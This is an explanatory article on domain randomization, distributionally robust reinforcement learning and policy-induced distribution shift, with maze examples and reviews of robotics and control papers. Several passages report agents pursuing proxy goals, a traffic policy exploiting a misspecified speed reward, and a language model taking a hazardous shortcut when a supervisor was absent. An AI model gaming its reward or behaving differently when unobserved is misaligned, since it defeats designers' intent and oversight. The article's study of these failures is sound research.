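# Domain randomization and distributionally robust reinforcement learning: what they protect against when environments change, and when the policy itself brings about new states

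## Two ways the states an agent meets can change

Domain randomization and distributionally robust reinforcement learning are methods for training agents to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. An agent trained in only one environment often does badly in a slightly different one. For example, a walking robot that learned on a dry simulated floor may fall on a wet one. Domain randomization varies features of the environment, such as friction, lighting or room layout, from one training attempt to the next. In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a set of environment models, any of which might describe the real world, and looks for the behavior that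 does as well as possible in the worst of them. A related family of methods trains the agent in the environments where it currently falls furthest short of what it could have achieved.

All these methods vary the environment, but the situations an agent meets also depend on its own actions. An agent that has become better at its task can reach situations that no weaker agent reached, and training in many environments may not prepare it for them. Such training also may not make the agent pursue the goal its designer intended if a simpler goal would have earned nearly the same reward in training.

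### States, levels and occupancy

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule for choosing the first state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

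In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The state records which cell the mouse is in and, if the mouse hasn't eaten the cheese yet, where the cheese is. The mouse can step in four directions, and it stays where it is if it steps into a wall. It gets a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the cheese and 0 for every other step.

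A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its return is the reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

A mouse starts one step below the junction of a small T-shaped maze. Each arm is one cell long and leads to an end cell. The cheese is in the left end cell, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A mouse that walks straight there gets its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A mouse that first wastes ten steps gets a return of 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

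Designers usually leave some features of an environment open, such as the layout of the walls, the starting cell or the position of the cheese. A level, written θ, is one setting of all these features. It fixes the first state and the transition probabilities, so the return becomes V(π, θ). During training, levels come from some distribution, and standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over it. The regret of a policy in a level is its shortfall from the best return that any policy could get there:

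G(π, θ) = max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ)

The dawdling mouse's regret is 0.81 − 0.28 = 0.53. Regret measures distance from the optimum, not harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that suboptimal performance can still be beneficial. They set the threshold between benefit and detriment at the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent.

The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time. For each state-action pair it is the discounted share of time that policy π, in level θ, spends taking action a in state s:

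d(π, θ)(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the mouse that walks straight to the cheese stays in the end cell afterwards, its occupancy is 0.1 for the starting cell, 0.09 for the junction, 0.081 for the left arm and 0.729 for the left end. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note in a slightly different scaling, the return is just the reward weighted by occupancy:

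V(π, θ) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ d(π, θ)(s, a) R(s, a)

In the T-maze the only rewarded step has occupancy 0.081, and 0.081 / 0.1 gives back the return of 0.81.

This identity implies that, if the reward function stays the same, a new situation can change an agent's return only by changing the agent's occupancy. It also implies that an error in the reward function at a state-action pair, however large, doesn't affect the return until the agent starts to visit that pair.

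### Learning the wrong goal and writing the wrong reward

The intended goal is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, here "reach the cheese". A proxy goal is a different reward function that favors much the same behavior in most training situations. If the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner of the training mazes, "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. A level with the cheese in the corner does not show which goal a mouse is pursuing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the level is a distinguishing level, where a mouse can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still score badly on the intended one.

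Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to a coin. During training, the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

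An agent that scores low in a new environment may have stopped functioning, so a low score alone does not show goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues therefore speak of goal misgeneralization only if the agent's trajectories are more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", which are policies without any goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. One of their agents had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its observations upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as ably and kept collecting negative reward, even though it could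 observe the reward.

To say that such an agent has a goal, Shah and colleagues require only that its behavior be consistent with one, not that the agent represent it internally. There is some evidence that agents' behavior is orderly enough to meet this requirement. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to fetch objects of particular shapes and colors, then gave them pairs of objects in combinations that training had not included. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, one score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would reach more often. However, both the agents and the mazes were small.

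Reward misspecification is an error in the training reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an example from a traffic simulator. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. A policy that controls a car on an on-ramp can raise the average speed by never letting the car merge, because the many cars already on the highway then don't have to slow down. The car stays stuck on the ramp, which makes the average commute longer. The paper sorts such errors into several types. A reward may include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, as when it underpenalizes hard acceleration. It may substitute one quantity for another, such as speed for commute time. Or it may cover too narrow a domain, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways, which can push congestion onto local streets.

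The two failures can look identical from the outside. Suppose one designer rewards a mouse for reaching the cheese, and another rewards a mouse for entering the corner because the cheese has always been there. In a new maze, both mice go to an empty corner. The first mouse has misgeneralized, and training it in some mazes with the cheese elsewhere might well correct it. The same training would not help the second mouse, because it would still be rewarded for entering the corner. More varied training can help only if the reward is correct in the added levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that it is, but concede that in practice reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

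*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives this distinction a standard experimental form. Each of its small test worlds has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. A world poses a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they match. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of these worlds and found both problems in GPT-5-mini. When a hazardous shortcut was available and a supervisor was sometimes absent, the model averaged 28.09 on the observed reward but 13.39 on the hidden one. In a lava world where the two functions match and the layout changes, it averaged −34.12, against a maximum of about 40. In the failed lava run that the paper describes, the model was still trying to get around the lava but misjudged its own position,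 so this was not goal misgeneralization.

Both errors can occur in the same system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that receives an imperfectly specified goal and then generalizes badly from it.

### Splitting the change

Now let an agent with policy π in level θ become an agent with policy π′ in level θ′. The change in the states and actions it meets is d(π′, θ′) − d(π, θ). Adding and subtracting d(π, θ′), the occupancy of the old policy in the new level, gives

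d(π′, θ′) − d(π, θ) = [d(π, θ′) − d(π, θ)] + [d(π′, θ′) − d(π, θ′)]

The first bracket is exogenous shift, in which the environment changes while the policy stays fixed. The second is policy-induced shift, in which the policy changes while the environment stays fixed. The same split works for distributions of levels, using occupancies averaged over the levels.

In exogenous shift, something other than the agent changes the states it meets, as when someone moves the mouse to a different starting cell or bricks up a passage overnight. The mouse has the same habits as the day before, but they now take it through different cells. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that predicts car crashes, learns from summer data and then encounters snowy roads, though it has no effect on the weather.

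Policy-induced shift can occur even if the maze stays the same. Suppose that ten bites in a row at one spot open a hole in a wall, and that behind the wall is a pantry. The maze's transition probabilities have always included this possibility. A clumsy mouse almost never bites ten times in the same place, so the pantry has almost no occupancy under its policy. A mouse that has learned to persist gets in. If the designer never considered what the reward should be in the pantry, that omission begins to matter in practice once the mouse learns to get there.

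Shah and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in a simulated forest. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer of them remained. It learned continually, and the environment was never reset. At first it acted at random, rarely chopped anything, and usually had ten trees around it. As it improved, it stripped most of its forests bare, then went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent's own improvement caused the shift, and the reward was correct throughout. Until the collapse, though, getting better at chopping had always earned more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" fit the agent's experience as well as "chop sustainably" did. Policy-induced shift can therefore expose a wrongly learned goal. It can also expose a wrongly written reward, as in the traffic case of Pan and colleagues, where only the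 larger policies found that stopping the car on the ramp earned more reward.

The split between the exogenous and policy-induced parts depends on which change is made first. In the T-maze, suppose the policy changes from π, "turn left at the junction", to π′, "go to the cheese", and the level changes from θ, with the cheese at the left end, to θ′, with the cheese at the right end. The comparison covers only the cells that the mouse occupies, because if the cheese's position counted too, every move of the cheese would register as an exogenous change, whatever the mouse did. Between the old situation and the new one, 0.81 of the mouse's discounted time moves from the left branch to the right. If the level changes first, the mouse still turns left, so the exogenous part is zero and the whole 0.81 is policy-induced. If the policy changes first, the mouse still goes left because the cheese is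 still there, so the policy-induced part is zero and the whole 0.81 is exogenous.

Statisticians who trace changes to their causes know this problem well. In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) study how much of a change in output comes from new inputs and how much from a new mechanism. They remove the dependence on order by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the same remedy for causes linked in a network. In the T-maze, this method assigns 0.405 each to the environment and the policy. The equal split is fair, but it hides the fact that neither change alone would have moved the mouse. For judging a training method, the formula's order, environment first, is probably more useful,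 since it measures how the existing policy performs in the new environment and then the effect of improving the policy there. If only the environment or only the policy changes, the order makes no difference.

### Other names for the same things

Papers use different terms for these changes. *OMPO* (2024) distinguishes "policy shifts" from "dynamics shifts" in much the same way, but measures both by the occupancy of triples (s, a, s′), because state-action pairs do not record what followed the action. Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any case in which an algorithm's behavior changes the distribution of its own inputs. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use "endogenous distribution shift" for the case in which other agents, such as nearby drivers, change their behavior in response to a new controller, so that the environment itself reacts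 to the policy. Sun, Qi and Shen (2025), in *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, use "endogenous" in a different sense. Their "endogenous robustness" is good performance while limited data leave the agent with a poor estimate of a fixed environment, and their "exogenous robustness" is protection against perturbations of the environment. Neither term concerns the states that a stronger policy brings about.

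Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reserve "distributional shift" for changes in the process that generates the interaction. They list five components that can change: the initial state, the observations, the transition dynamics, the reward mechanism, and the implementation of the policy, for instance when it runs at lower numerical precision. They exclude differences that arise only because the agent has kept learning. By this definition, the mouse in the pantry has undergone no distributional shift. Wibowo and colleagues also warn that robustness to a change in one component does not establish robustness to a change in another. A claim that a method is "robust to distributional shift" may not cover policy-induced shift.

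Even the term "agent-induced" can mislead. Shah and colleagues apply it to an agent that learned to gather apples and shields in a world with monsters. It learned in 25-step episodes, and they then tested it in 200-step episodes. After the first 25 steps, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. The agent's actions produced the monster-free states, but its policy was the same in the short and long episodes. Only the episode length changed, so the shift is exogenous by the formula above.

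### Four views of the remedy

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects three ways of choosing training levels with three old rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Domain randomization treats every level as equally likely and maximizes the average return, which corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Training against the worst level follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and distributionally robust methods apply the same rule to a set of models around a best estimate. Training on the levels where regret is highest follows Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue for minimax regret as a defense against goal misgeneralization, based on proofs and experiments with simulated mice in mazes.

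Each of these rules is a way of choosing θ. On a fourth view, policy-induced shift is a separate problem that needs its own treatment. Even if a designer moves the walls and the cheese in every possible way, training will never include the inside of the pantry, because the mice do not yet bite hard enough to get in. Once one of them does, the outcome depends on whether the reward is correct there.

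## Training across randomized environments

Robot engineers prefer to train robots mostly in simulators, because deep reinforcement learning may need millions of attempts and a real robot that tries random movements can damage itself or its surroundings. However, no simulator matches reality exactly, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. Physics simulators usually leave out effects such as gear backlash, wear and the bending of soft parts, and simulated images lack the detail and noise of real ones. Some policies learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator and then fail on the real robot.

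One way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is to measure the real system and tune the simulator to match, but this is slow and error-prone. Domain randomization instead varies the simulator's settings so widely during training that their exact values matter less. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, argued that with enough variability "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". The designer then doesn't need to know the friction of the real floor, only a range that includes it. If it does, the move from simulator to reality is an exogenous shift of a kind the policy has already encountered many times in training.

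### The objective and the training loop

Let p be a fixed distribution over levels. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return over that distribution:

max over π of E[V(π, θ)], with θ drawn from p

Each level counts toward the average return in proportion to its probability. If all levels offer similar returns, a policy that fails completely in one level out of a thousand loses only about a thousandth of the achievable average.

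Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a level θ from p, and set the simulator's masses, friction, starting positions and so on to match.
2. Run the current policy in that level for one episode. Most settings stay fixed until the episode ends, but sensor noise changes at every step.
3. Record the states, actions and rewards.
4. Adjust the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.
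5. Draw a new level and start again.

The policy doesn't receive θ as an input, because nobody could supply it on the real robot, but parts of the learning system used only in training can. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave the simulator's true settings to a second network, which was used only in training to estimate how much reward would follow each action. Their policy learned from about 100 million simulated samples, which took roughly eight hours to generate on 100 processor cores.

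### What each kind of variation does

The simplest thing to vary is the initial state. A mouse that always starts in the same cell of the same maze can reach the cheese with a memorized sequence of steps. If the starting cell varies, a fixed sequence no longer works, and the policy has to respond to where the mouse is. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They placed the puck and the target at random in each episode but always started the arm in the same pose. The policy therefore practiced with many puck positions but never practiced starting from an unusual pose.

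When the dynamics vary, an agent can't simply ignore a property such as friction, because the right push depends on it. It has to either find a way of pushing that works tolerably well on every surface or work out what the surface is like and adjust. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. They also varied the time between actions to imitate the delays of a real controller.

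Some physical effects have no setting in the simulator. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues added models of a few such effects, including backlash, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They also disturbed the simulation with randomly generated neural networks to stand in for the effects they had not modeled.

Varying the observations can teach a network to ignore part of what it sees. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal reason. Suppose an image depends on a relevant factor x, such as an object's pose, and an irrelevant factor e, such as its texture, and the two vary independently. A network learns to predict a quantity y from the image by minimizing its average error over all combinations of x and e. If y doesn't depend on e, letting the prediction vary with texture doesn't reduce the average error and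 usually increases it, so training pushes the network to ignore texture. The designer has to judge correctly which factors are irrelevant. If a red casing meant an object was hot, randomizing colors would remove a clue the robot needed.

Sensor noise is slightly different because the true position of a finger matters, but any single reading of it is unreliable. A policy trained with noise learns not to react sharply to one reading. Akkaya and colleagues used both noise that changed at every step and noise that stayed the same for a whole episode, much like the error of a badly calibrated sensor.

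### Why memory matters

Suppose a mouse faces two identical levers. In half the levels the left lever drops a food pellet, and in the other half the right one does. The mouse gets 100 presses. A policy without memory presses the left lever with some fixed probability q each time. Its expected total is 100q pellets in the levels where the left lever works and 100(1 − q) in the others, so it averages 50 across all levels whatever q is. A policy with memory can press left once, then keep pressing left if a pellet drops and switch if not. It gets 100 pellets in the first case and 99 in the second, for an average of 99.5.

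The memoryless policy has to compromise between levels that call for different actions. The policy with memory uses its first actions partly to test which level it is in, then acts as if it had been trained for that level. A recurrent network can provide this memory by carrying a summary of earlier steps forward. Peng and colleagues used a common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory). They did not explicitly train it to estimate friction or mass, but it could learn to do so because better guesses about the level lead to more reward.

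### From a tabletop camera to a robot hand

Tobin and colleagues worked on vision rather than a full reinforcement learning problem. They trained networks to locate geometric objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera image. Every training image came from a simulator that covered surfaces in deliberately unrealistic flat colors, gradients and checkerboards. They also varied the lights and the camera position, and added up to ten distractor objects. On 480 real photographs, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

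Training without distractors raised the average error on real scenes with distractors from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. The error for an object alone on the table barely changed, from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm, so training with distractors helped mainly in cluttered scenes. Accuracy also fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Adding noise to the images made almost no difference.

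Peng and colleagues extended domain randomization from perception to control. They compared four policies in simulation and on a real arm, and counted an attempt as a success if the puck ended at the target.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, with memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Randomized training, no memory but the last 8 states and actions as input | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
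| Randomized training, no memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| No randomization, no memory | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

The benefit of randomization is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few attempts. The benefit of memory is less certain, since the success rate of 0.67 has a margin of ±0.14. The researchers also retrained the memory-equipped policy, each time holding one kind of variation fixed. Its success rate on the real arm fell to 0.25 without sensor noise, 0.29 without variable delays, 0.48 with fixed puck friction and 0.64 with fixed arm masses. The original policy also succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers taped a bag of chips under the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

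In both projects, people chose the ranges by hand. Akkaya and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, automated the choice with a method they called automatic domain randomization. Each parameter's range starts as a single value measured on the real robot. The algorithm then picks a parameter, sets it to one end of its range, draws the other parameters from their own ranges, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them and moves the end outward a little if the average is above an upper threshold, or back in if it is below a lower one. The ranges therefore widen only as the policy learns to handle them.

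The team tested this on a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 targets in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. A longer and larger training run raised the real-hand average to 32.0. Each real-hand average comes from ten attempts.

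The hand-chosen ranges were at some disadvantage because the team had tuned them for an earlier version of the hardware and simulator. A policy from that earlier project averaged 18.8 on the old setup but only 4.0 on the new one. The comparison still shows that a simulated score can be a poor guide to real performance. The two policies with equal training time scored almost the same in simulation, but one did about five times as well on the real hand.

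The same hand later solved a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program computed the sequence of turns, and the learned policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. Randomization raised the vision network's error in estimating the cube's orientation from about 4° to 6.5° on simulated images, but lowered it from about 129° to 7.8° on real ones.

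Akkaya and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently wide range of levels forces a policy to learn how to adapt. A network has limited capacity, so with enough levels it can't store a separate solution for each one, and a general procedure for adjusting to the current level works better.

### When the real world is in the set

These experiments show that domain randomization can work, but they don't explain when it should. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) gave one of the first theoretical answers in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They treat the simulator as a set of levels and assume that one of them, θ*, is the real world. Training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return when every level is equally likely. They study that policy's regret in the real level, G(π, θ*), using undiscounted rewards summed over T steps.

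For a finite set of levels, they prove that this regret grows no faster than the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the task runs four times as long, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound on regret per step halves. If every two levels differ clearly in the effect of at least one action, as the lever levels do, the regret grows only with a power of the logarithm of T. Without that condition, no policy can guarantee better than square-root growth.

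The core of the proof is a comparison with a hypothetical policy that tests its environment, adapts, and has a regret of at most C in every level. Over M levels, that policy's regrets add up to at most MC. The policy from domain randomization has the highest average return, so its regrets have the smallest possible sum, which is also at most MC. Because regret is never negative, its regret in any single level, including the real one, is at most MC.

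Widening the randomization weakens this guarantee, because the bound grows with the number of levels, M. For an infinite set, Chen and colleagues replace M with one divided by the probability of drawing a level close to the real one. If only one draw in a thousand is that close, the factor is 1,000. They also assume that the policy's return changes smoothly between the real level and those near it. Without such a condition, the regret can grow in proportion to T, so the policy may keep losing a fixed share of the possible reward.

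The theorem depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time, so it can recover from its mistakes. The mouse at the levers could recover from one wrong press, but if the wrong lever opened a trapdoor, it would learn this too late. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the regret can again grow in proportion to T. The second assumption is that the real world belongs to the set of levels. The theorem therefore assumes that reality is just another variation, and an engineer has to defend that assumption separately for each robot.

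### Linear systems, where exact comparisons are possible

Control engineers have a standard test problem that is simple enough for sharper results, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The next state is a linear function of the present state and the control input, plus random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise

The cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the input, so it penalizes both large deviations and strong corrections. The controller is a matrix K that sets the input to uₜ = Kxₜ. If the engineer knows A and B, a standard formula gives the best K. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study how to choose K when the engineer has to estimate A and B from N experiments, in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*.

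The experiments give a best estimate and a region around it that very probably contains the true system. Three methods use these results to choose a controller. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact and uses the best controller for it. Robust control, in the version analyzed here, minimizes the largest shortfall from optimal performance anywhere in the region. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the region.

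With enough data, the excess cost of all three methods falls at least in proportion to 1/N, so twice as many experiments halve the bound. The methods differ in the number in front. Let W be a matrix that combines the sensitivity of the cost to errors in the parameters with the uncertainty that one experiment leaves about them. Up to constant factors, the leading terms of the bounds are

certainty equivalence and domain randomization: trace(W) / N

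robust control: d‖W‖ / N

where d is the number of unknown parameters, the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and ‖W‖ measures the largest effect in any direction. If W is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 1, the first expression is 6/N and the second is 12/N. The robust bound counts every parameter as if it were as troublesome as the worst one. Earlier work had shown that no method can beat the first expression by more than a constant factor, so domain randomization makes efficient use of plentiful data. Fujinami and colleagues believe that robust control really is less efficient, but they have not proved it.

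The ranking may change if data are scarce. Suppose the true system is xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + uₜ + noise, which drifts away from zero if left alone, and an engineer estimates the coefficient 1.05 as 1.01. In the paper's example, certainty equivalence gives uₜ = −0.0424xₜ. The controlled system multiplies its state by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 at each step, so it still drifts away, and its long-run cost is infinite. A controller designed for the largest plausible coefficient would apply a stronger correction and stabilize the system. The paper proves that robust control can need fewer experiments than certainty equivalence before its guarantee applies.

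Fujinami and colleagues hoped that a wide sampling distribution would give domain randomization the same protection, but they could not prove it. Because domain randomization optimizes average performance, they could not rule out that a very wide distribution would produce a controller that does well on most sampled systems but very badly on those close to the true one. Their proof requires more experiments for domain randomization than for certainty equivalence. In simulations of a system with three state variables, however, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and domain randomization improved faster than robust control as data accumulated.

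A small hardware test supports the same conclusion. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers on a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorized arm has to balance upright, using rough estimates of its physical parameters. The controller trained with domain randomization kept the rod upright and near the center more often than the one that treated the estimates as exact. Balancing a rod is much easier than handling a Rubik's cube, but this comparison is closer to the theory because the two controllers differ mainly in how they treat uncertainty.

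In the same paper, Fujinami and colleagues examined whether ordinary training can find the best controller. Policy gradient methods improve a controller in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The average cost over several systems is not bowl-shaped, so these steps might stop at a poor solution. Fujinami and colleagues proved that the methods reach the best controller for a fixed sample of systems if the systems are similar enough. The sample only approximates the full distribution, and the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

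Robot training usually draws new levels continually, as in the loop above. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) extended the theory to this case in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*. They proved that if each step uses enough freshly drawn systems, training very probably gets within any chosen distance of the lowest possible average cost. They also simulated a cart balancing a pole whose length varied from 0.2 to 0.8 meters. Drawing eight new systems at each step gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing the same eight, but took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1.

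The proof covers only very similar systems, whose matrices differ by at most 1/50,000, or much less if the systems are hard to control. The method also worked in the cart example, where the systems vary far more. Fujinami and colleagues found no case in which too much variation made training fail, except where no single controller could have stabilized every system.

### Wide ranges and timid policies

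A common objection to domain randomization is that wide ranges make a policy overly cautious. A robot trained to walk on both ice and carpet, for example, may shuffle slowly over both. Theory partly supports this objection. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues weakens as levels unlike the real one make up more of the distribution. The general bound for linear systems contains a term that grows with the variance of the sampling distribution, so the bound stays high if the range stays wide as data accumulate.

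Wider ranges can also slow learning. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges of four widths, and training took longer as the ranges widened. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would never succeed often enough to learn anything. But their policy with the widest automatic ranges performed best on the real hand, and it averaged 46.7 out of 50 in simulation. Its training was longer and larger in scale, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it does show that a policy trained on very wide ranges need not be overly cautious. Memory probably helps, since a policy that can identify the surface needs to be cautious only for its first few steps.

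Automatic domain randomization addresses the slow learning by starting with narrow parameter ranges. It adjusts them using only simulated performance, so it doesn't establish whether the final ranges include real-world conditions. It also varies only the parameters that people have chosen.

Other methods use real data to set the ranges. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), as summarized in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), repeatedly adjusts the distribution of simulator settings so that the policy's behavior in simulation matches its behavior in reality. This method loses one advantage of domain randomization, training without real-world trials, but it devotes less training to conditions the policy will never meet. Similarly, the sampling region for linear systems shrinks around the estimate as more experiments come in.

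A designer can also keep the range and change how much the bad levels count. Fujinami and colleagues tried this in their policy gradient paper by replacing the average cost with a quantity called entropic risk:

(1/t) log E[exp(t × cost)]

Suppose two levels are equally likely and a controller's cost is 1 in one of them and 3 in the other. The average cost is 2, while the entropic risk is about 2.43 for t = 1 and 2.93 for t = 10. As t approaches zero, the risk approaches the average, which domain randomization minimizes. As t grows, the risk approaches the worst case, which robust control addresses. In their pendulum simulation, gradient steps still converged with t = 1, though they have no proof of convergence in general.

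## Planning for the worst dynamics in a set

A policy with a high average return can still fail badly in some levels. Suppose one policy gets a return of 1 in 99 levels out of 100 and 0 in the last one, while a more careful policy gets 0.9 in all of them. Domain randomization maximizes the average, so it selects the first policy, which averages 0.99. If a return of 0 means that a robot has fallen down the stairs, its owner may well prefer the second. A designer can get the second policy by judging each policy by its worst return instead of its average. The designer then has to say which levels are possible, but not how likely each one is.

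Robust Markov decision processes apply this idea to planning. The designer starts with a nominal model, usually a best estimate of the transition probabilities, and defines an uncertainty set of other models around it. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning does the same when the nominal model has to be estimated from samples.

Errors in the estimated probabilities are another reason for caution. Ordinary planning treats these estimates as exact, but Iyengar (2002) warned in *Robust dynamic programming* that the resulting policy can be quite sensitive to small errors in them. The errors also don't cancel out, because a planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated return from many will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Ou and Bi (2024) point out in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that this "optimizer's curse" is worse in sequential problems, where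 the same wrong belief affects every step.

### The objective

Let V(π, P) be the return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and let U be the uncertainty set. The objective is

max over π of [min over P in U of V(π, P)]

Planning for the worst dynamics in a set of models U can be described as a game between the planner and an imaginary adversary. The planner commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the model in U where that policy does worst. If the best policy has an expected return of 5 in this game, its expected return is at least 5 in every model in U, and therefore in the real world if the real world belongs to U. This guarantee applies to an average over chance events, so a single run can still go badly, even in a favorable model.

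The theory of domain randomization assumed that the real world was among the training levels. Here, the corresponding assumption is that the set contains the true transition probabilities, and data can give this some support. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a record of past transitions to construct a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With at least that confidence, the policy's actual return is no lower than its worst-case return over the set.

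### Robust value iteration

Ordinary planning rests on the Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the best return that any policy can get starting from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The robust version replaces the known probabilities with the worst ones available:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′)]

Here U(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to solve this equation by repeated approximation:

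1. Give every state a starting value, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) that makes the average of the current next-state values as low as possible.
3. Multiply that average by γ and add R(s, a). This is the action's worst-case value.
4. Give each state the highest worst-case value among its actions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values barely change. The policy then takes the action with the highest worst-case value in each state.

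For example, a mouse stands next to the cheese on a slippery floor. A step toward the cheese succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and otherwise the mouse stays where it is. Eating the cheese takes one more action, gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the first round gives the cheese cell a value of 1 and leaves the mouse's cell at 0. After that, the worst success probability is always 0.8, so each round sets the value of the mouse's cell to 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × its old value). The value goes from 0.72 to 0.850, 0.873 and 0.877, and converges to 0.878.

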